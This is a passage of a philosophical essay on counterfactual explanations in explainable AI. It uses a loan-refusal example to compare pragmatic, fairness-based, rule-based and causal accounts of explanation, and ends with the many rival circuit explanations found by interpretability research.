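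Accounts that rely on the asker's interests assume that someone is trying to answer the question. Harding and colleagues build this assumption into their model, in which a speaker predicts what the listener will do after hearing each possible answer. The speaker favours the answer with the best results for the listener, after subtracting the effort of producing and understanding it. In this model, an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener achieve her goals.

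Suppose a lender refuses identical applications from two people, each of whom would give up if she got no explanation. One could earn more and pay off her debt, so hearing {a,b} is worth 6 to her. The other is retired and can't raise her income, so hearing {a,b} is worth nothing to her. Either could use {g} to make a complaint worth 4. A helpful lender would tell the first about {a,b} and the second about {g}.

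Now suppose the lender cares about its own results. It gains 1 if an applicant improves her finances and applies again, and loses 5 if she complains. It will tell both applicants about {a,b}, which is no use to the retired one. The calculation is the same as before, but it uses the lender's interests instead of the applicant's.

She may also draw a false conclusion from it. In the model, a sophisticated listener learns from the speaker's choice as well as from the literal meaning. Imagine that the retired applicant thinks there is a 50% chance that the lender's model is the one we know, and a 50% chance that it ignores age and approves on (a and b) or (a and c). She hears {a,b}. What she should now believe about age depends on how the lender chooses:

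| How the lender chooses | Chance that the model uses age |
|---|---|
| It gives the answer that helps her most | 0% |
| It picks a minimal change set at random | 40% |
| It always reports {a,b} | 50% |

A helpful lender with an age rule would have told her about {g}, so if she trusts the lender, she concludes from its silence that there is no such rule. A lender choosing at random would say {a,b} one time in three if the model uses age and one time in two if it doesn't. If she started at even odds, the probability that the model uses age is now (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2), or 40%. If the lender always says {a,b}, she learns nothing about age. She will be badly misled if she assumes the lender is being helpful when it isn't, even though {a,b} is true.

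The pragmatic view explains why a cooperative speaker may leave things out. The main weakness in the lender's defence is that the provider usually makes the selection, and its interests may be opposed to the applicant's, as in explanation hacking. In other cases the selection reflects nobody's interests, because the program kept the first result from a random search.

### Fair and adequate explanations

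Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, keep the idea that an explanation should answer the asker's question, but they allow for an explainer who doesn't want to answer it. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 and tells her she would have got it if she earned €100,000. This is true, but she would also have got the loan on her actual salary if she had been a man.

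Asher and colleagues find the bank's answer partial in several ways. The bank doesn't say what has to stay the same, although a salary of €100,000 might not help someone with a conviction for serious fraud. It also doesn't give a rule that covers other applicants, and it leaves out other changes that would have reversed this particular decision. Asher and colleagues' term for this multiplicity is overdetermination, which occurs when at least two minimal changes would reverse a decision. Overdetermination allows the bank to hide its bias behind a true statement about salary.

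Asher and colleagues decide what the bank should have said by starting from why she asked. People ask why when a decision surprises them, so something in their beliefs needs correcting. This is the "asker's conundrum", which an adequate explanation resolves. If she didn't realise that a feature counted, she needs a counterfactual that changes that feature. If she knew it counted but thought her own value was good enough, she needs to know what value would have been good enough.

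Our applicant might believe that lenders consider only income, debt and time in the job. She could easily be wrong about her finances, about whether age counts, or about both. Either {a,b} or {a,c} would correct the first mistake, but only {g} would correct the second.

An explanation could resolve her conundrum and still leave out a bias she doesn't suspect. Asher and colleagues therefore add a fairness condition, which requires the explanation to reveal every prejudicial factor that affected her, whether or not she asked about it. If age counts as prejudicial and her conundrum is about her finances, {a,b} and {g} together would meet their formal conditions, but {a,b} alone would not, even if it answered exactly what she asked.

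The definition of a prejudicial factor needs more work. Under it, a model has a biased dependency on a factor if changing that factor reverses the decision, and still reverses it when combined with some other change that wouldn't reverse it alone. Age meets this definition in the loan example because being under 50 gets the applicant approved with or without lower debt. But ordinary criteria meet it too. For the applicant who is 10 short, raising income by 10 reverses the decision whether or not savings also rise by 1. The definition identifies what the decision depends on, but someone still has to judge which of those factors are unfair.

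Asher and colleagues also exclude counterfactuals beyond some distance from the actual case, because a very different applicant is no longer a version of the same person. They say the right limit depends partly on what the explainer believes about the asker. In the first section, {a,b} is at distance 3 and {g} is at distance 5, so a limit of 4 would remove {g} from the explanation. A lender that could set the limit would regain most of its freedom to choose which counterfactuals to give.

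Their most practical idea concerns how an applicant could get a fair explanation from an unwilling bank. They treat the exchange as a game and compare the moves she might have:

- If she can only ask for another counterfactual, the bank can make her go through every possible change within the distance limit before it gives her the one she needs. The number of changes can grow exponentially with the number of features.
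- If she can ask about particular changes, she can direct the search. Finding the full explanation is still as hard as any problem in a standard class of local search problems.
- If she can challenge the bank by claiming that certain facts about her should have been enough, the bank has to correct or complete her claim. The number of moves she needs then grows only in proportion to the number of counterfactuals in the explanation.

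Our applicant could say, "My income, my debt and my time in the job should have been enough." Her age is the only feature she hasn't mentioned, so the lender would have to reply that those three would have been enough if she were under 50. She would learn about the age rule even though she hadn't suspected it.

This works so quickly because the rules of the game require the bank to answer a challenge cooperatively. In real life, a regulator or a court would have to enforce that. The results are also purely mathematical, and people might struggle to think of good challenges when a model has hundreds of features. Still, a challenge seems a better use of an applicant's time than asking for another counterfactual, because it makes the lender respond to what she believes.

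### How far the lender's defence goes

The pragmatic view does justify giving a single counterfactual in some cases. If our applicant asks for the quickest way to qualify, and {a,b} is the quickest for her, the lender can reasonably leave out the other two. For Lewis, the merit of an explanation lies in "addressing the right question", and {a,b} does that. It would be strange to call the answer defective for omitting something she could look into later.

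If she asks whether her age made a difference, {a,b} doesn't answer her question, even if it is true, minimal or closest. The lender can't appeal to her interests to justify a choice it made to avoid a complaint. It would need to give and defend a separate justification, such as a rule that the law requires or a legitimate reason for secrecy.

A random choice may happen to give the applicant what she wanted. Lewis thinks an act of explaining isn't fully satisfactory if the explainer had no good reason to believe what turned out to be correct. A lender that runs its model knows that {a,b} is valid, but if it picked {a,b} at random, it has no reason to think {a,b} is relevant to her. The next applicant with the same question and finances might hear about {g} instead.

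The hardest cases are probably the most common ones, where the lender sends a letter without knowing what the applicant wants to find out. It can't fit the explanation to her question, and she may not yet know enough to ask the right one. Railton points out that nobody expects scientists to write out an entire ideal text, and that they aim instead to be able to produce any part of it. A lender could similarly send a short first answer, say that other changes would also have worked, and then answer whatever she asked next, including whether her age had mattered. If it doesn't take her questions, it can't say that it chose the explanation to suit her interests, because it never found out what they were.

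## Is the explanation a counterfactual or the pattern behind them?

Suppose the lender does take questions, and our applicant collects one true statement after another about what would have got her the loan. Some philosophers think she would still lack an explanation, because nobody has told her the rule that connects those statements. On their view, even a perfectly chosen counterfactual is an incomplete explanation.

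### The rule behind the cases

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, takes this view from the philosopher James Woodward. On this view, an explanation combines a generalisation, which relates changes in one thing to changes in another, with a statement of the actual values. The generalisation must give the right result for the actual case and for at least one case with a different outcome. For the lender who adds up income and savings, "We approve anyone whose income and savings come to 100 or more, and yours come to 90" meets this standard. "You would have got the loan with an income of 70" doesn't, because it gives a single case and no rule.

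Buijsman thinks a lone counterfactual explains something only if it suggests a rule. When a baseball breaks a window, it helps to hear that a slower ball would have left the glass intact, because we can guess that glass breaks when a ball hits it above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, since the ball would have dropped before reaching it, but someone who didn't think of gravity would learn very little from that.

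When a counterfactual explains a loan decision, people guess the rule from what they know about banks, but a complex model may not follow that rule. Choosing a close counterfactual doesn't solve this. In one of Buijsman's examples, an image classifier mistook a dragonfly on a yellow shovel for a banana, but labelled the picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The change in colour is small, but it makes sense only once we suspect that the classifier takes mostly yellow pictures for bananas.

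If our applicant heard {a,b} (higher income and lower debt) and concluded that the lender approves people with both and refuses everyone else, she would be wrong about 7 of the 16 possible applications. The same inference from {g} (under 50) would be wrong about 3. The lender's points system fits on one line and classifies all 16 correctly. For the lender with 20 conditions, the rule "any ten will do" replaces a list of 184,756 minimal change sets.

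Buijsman doesn't think a list of cases makes a good explanation, however long it is. A table of every possible application and its decision would predict the model's decisions perfectly, but it would be like answering a child who asks why a bird is a robin by listing robin sightings. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) makes a similar point about physics, where researchers look for the governing equations and wouldn't accept a few counterfactual cases as an explanation.

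The experimental evidence for rules is weaker than the philosophical argument. Buijsman cites a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues of a system that advised on insulin doses. People who saw two example cases with each decision did no better than people with no explanation, either at identifying the important factor or at predicting the system's advice. People who saw rules got better at identifying the factor but not at predicting. One of the rules was that the system would have advised a normal dose if the person had drunk one unit of alcohol or less. This is a counterfactual explanation that gives a range instead of an exact value. The study therefore supports stating the threshold but doesn't show that general rules work better than counterfactuals.

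### How general should the rule be?

Buijsman considers an explanation deeper if it answers more questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. It can do this by being more accurate, using more abstract terms or covering a broader range of cases, including other models. For example, one image classifier used human fingers to recognise tench, a kind of fish, because the training photos mostly showed anglers holding their catch. A more abstract explanation is that an irrelevant feature went together with the right answer in the data, so relying on it was an easy way to be accurate. That also explains why a hiring program might reject women who apply for engineering jobs, which a description of the fish classifier alone could not explain.

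A rule can also be too general. *The Philosophy of X in XAI* (McDonnell, 2023) takes the standard example from a 1992 article by the philosopher Stephen Yablo and applies it to AI. A pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red patches, pecks at a scarlet one. "Because it was scarlet" is true, but it suggests that she wouldn't have pecked at crimson. "Because it was coloured" is too general, because it suggests that she would have pecked at blue. "Because it was red" avoids both mistakes.

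If our applicant is 57, the lender has a similar choice. "You would have got the loan at 45" is too specific, like "scarlet", because the applicant might think that 49 would have been too old. "You would have got it if you were younger" is too general, like "coloured", because 55 would still have been too old. "You would have got it if you were under 50" is at the right level. Programs that return exact values tend to give answers that are too specific.

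The right level also depends on the available alternatives. McDonnell points out that if the laboratory has only scarlet and transparent patches, all three answers about Sophie are harmless, because nobody there could try crimson or blue.

Buijsman discusses an even broader answer, that Sophie pecked because she met "something stimulating", meaning a red patch, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to her brain. This would cover every case where she pecks, but it poorly explains why she pecked at the patch, because once she saw red the other three made no difference. Buijsman therefore wants explanations to be specific as well as abstract, and to leave out whatever is irrelevant to the case.

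Our applicant can still be given the whole rule, even though it is also a list of alternatives, because her question is like asking why Sophie *didn't* peck. Sophie didn't peck because there was no red patch, no food, no tickle and no signal. Any one of them would have made her peck, so none is irrelevant by Buijsman's definition. An approval can have a short explanation, such as that the applicant is under 50, but a refusal happens only when every route to approval fails. A lender that mentions only one route therefore can't justify leaving out the others by calling them irrelevant.

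### A list of all the causes

*Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) examines whether a counterfactual identifies the causes of a decision, not whether it is an explanation. On Woodward's definition, a feature is a cause if some change to it, with everything else held fixed, would change the output. When several features have to change together, Baron calls each of them part of a cause. So our applicant's age caused the refusal by itself, her income and debt were parts of a second cause, and her income and time in the job were parts of a third.

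Every valid counterfactual therefore gives some causal information. Baron calls this partial understanding, and says full understanding requires knowing all the causes. Standard methods can't guarantee full understanding because they report only the closest counterfactuals, and a feature may change the decision only at a more distant value. Baron imagines a loan applicant, Alex, who suspects that the bank's model used his race. The bank could choose a distance measure that always puts changes of race furthest away, and then its explanations would never mention race. Without a complete list, Alex can't tell whether a complaint would be worth making.

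Baron's definition of part of a cause is too broad. Changing our applicant's postcode and age together flips the decision, so even an irrelevant postcode would count as part of a cause. The obvious fix is to require the group of features to be subset-minimal. Baron's full causal information then amounts to the complete list of minimal change sets.

His remedy is to give people two lists. The first is guaranteed to include every cause and part of a cause, which would help people understand and contest the decision. He suggests putting it in a searchable database, so that an applicant who suspected age discrimination could look up age without reading the rest. The second list contains a few practical counterfactuals to help people plan.

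This seems a sensible division of labour, but Baron leaves open whether anyone can compute the first list for realistic models. It is easy for decision trees, but even finding one closest counterfactual can be hard for neural networks. A database also doesn't provide a generalisation. Someone could search the 20-condition lender's 184,756 entries and never notice that any ten conditions would do.

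### The core and the periphery

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want something shorter than a complete list. An apple falls from a tree because its stem weakens as it ripens and the Earth pulls it down. The moon's gravity also makes a tiny difference, but you can understand why the apple fell without knowing about it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call dependencies like the stem and the Earth's pull core and those like the moon's gravity peripheral, and they want explanations to give the core ones. This is why they want the bank to mention age in their retirement and debt case.

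They also accept physically impossible counterfactuals, as long as the model allows them, because the aim is to understand the model. A lender couldn't leave out {g} on the grounds that people don't get younger.

They mention several possible signs of the core. A core counterfactual might be the closest to the decision boundary, involve features that matter in many people's decisions, or involve the feature with the most weight. In the loan example, each test can favour either age or income:

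| Test | A version that favours age | A version that favours income |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the boundary | Every change counts 1, so {g} is closest | Income counts 2, debt 1, time in the job 2 and age 5, so {a,b} is closest |
| Stable across people | Among all applicants, switching age changes 65% of decisions and switching income changes 28% | Among applicants aged 50 or over, switching income changes 70% and switching age changes 65% |
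| Heaviest weight | Compared with someone who has all four advantages, age gets 14/24 of the credit and income 6/24 | Compared with someone over 50 who has the other three, income gets 4/6 and age gets none |

The middle row uses the same shares of applicants as before, and the last row uses Shapley values.

Each test requires choosing a distance measure, a group of people or someone to compare the applicant with. These choices needn't be arbitrary. A lender that uses the model on everyone has a good reason to average over everyone, but our applicant could just as reasonably ask what matters for people over 50, and she would get a different answer. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that counterfactual methods may be the wrong tool for finding the core.

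One test, which needs no weights or comparison group, counts a feature as core if it belongs to every abductive explanation, meaning that changing it alone could flip the decision. Only age passes, which is a good reason to call it core here. But the test doesn't work in general. If an applicant meets none of the 20 conditions, no feature passes. If a model would approve anyone with an income of a billion pounds, income passes for every refused applicant who earns less, however little it matters in practice.

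### Incomplete or incompatible?

Disagreement about the core is milder than disagreement between rival theories. If the evidence in a murder case fits two suspects equally well, and only one person did it, then one of the theories is false and investigators need more evidence to rule it out. As *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out, when incompatible explanations imply the same observations, those observations can't establish which is true. But the lender can check that all three of our applicant's counterfactuals are true, so someone who knows only one of them needs to hear the others.

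Claims about how a model works inside can contradict each other. The lender's decisions fit both a points system and a decision tree, but a program that only adds up points isn't following the tree. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to settle such questions by looking inside a neural network for the algorithm it uses and the parts that carry it out.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single answer. They trained networks on simple logical tasks, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. In one XOR network they found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

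They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where the internal values matched those in the algorithm. A match required that changing a value in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network had the same effect on the output. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

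As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and the same way of simplifying the network, but name different algorithms or different locations. This definition may count too many pairs as incompatible. If two circuits could each produce the right output alone, both are sufficient, much as {a,b} and {g} are. They conflict only if someone presents each as *the* mechanism. Two explanations that assign different logic gates to the same neuron are harder to reconcile.

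They also say that the lack of a unique explanation may not matter to an engineer who only wants to predict and control the network. For people who want to know what the network is really doing, they suggest stricter criteria, but simplicity alone didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. There may not be a unique explanation, just as classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

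These were toy networks, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found similar disagreement in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Mahale ran a circuit-finding tool on one language task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim about how the model did the task, and pairs of these claims differed 73% of the time. The most common claim attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers, and the second most common to its late layers. Part of the disagreement was about circuit size, but when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the claims still differed 27% of the time about which layers were involved. Nobody yet knows whether this is also true of much larger models.

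*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers who can't narrow the candidates down to one explanation report the whole class of equally good ones, not an arbitrary member of it. The same advice suits counterfactuals, but for a different reason. Researchers who list rival mechanisms don't know which is right, whereas a lender that lists several counterfactuals is telling the applicant more about the decision.

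### When the rule is too complex to state

Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that a rule is often unavailable. The pattern of inputs and outputs may be too complicated to put into a few sentences. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly to avoid describing the inside of a complex model, but a rule could avoid that too, because Woodward's kind of generalisation can be about inputs and outputs alone.

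In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez quotes Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model", so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. This matters little for our lender's rule, which is short enough to state exactly, but the argument probably holds for a neural network with hundreds of features.

Once a summary is only approximate, the problem of rival theories returns. Suppose our lender wants to announce a shorter rule. It could say that it approves people who are under 50 or have both a higher income and lower debt. Or it could replace lower debt in that rule with a longer time in the job. The two rules are equally short, and each gives the right decision for 15 of the 16 possible applications. But they give opposite decisions for a 55-year-old with a higher income and lower debt who is new to the job. Both rules are false as general statements,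 whereas the counterfactuals {a,b} and {a,c} are both exactly true.

Buijsman accepts some inaccuracy and suggests that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger, slightly more accurate one. That is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know how the model generally behaves, but riskier for our applicant, whose own case might be the exception. If she heard only the second summary, she would see no point in paying off her debt, although both paying it off and earning more would get her the loan.

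*Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) addresses models whose decision boundaries are too complex to describe as a whole. It uses a regression equation to generalise about the model's behaviour, but only around a particular case. A lender could run the model on similar applications to see how often the equation mispredicts its decisions, then send the equation along with an exact counterfactual.

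Páez thinks that we should judge understanding by what people can do with it, such as correctly predicting what would happen in other cases, and that the detail they need depends on the context. By this measure, either of the short summaries would help our applicant more than {a,b} alone. From {a,b}, she could identify at most four of the eleven applications that the lender would approve. With one of the summaries, she would predict 15 of the 16 decisions correctly, but she wouldn't know which prediction was wrong.
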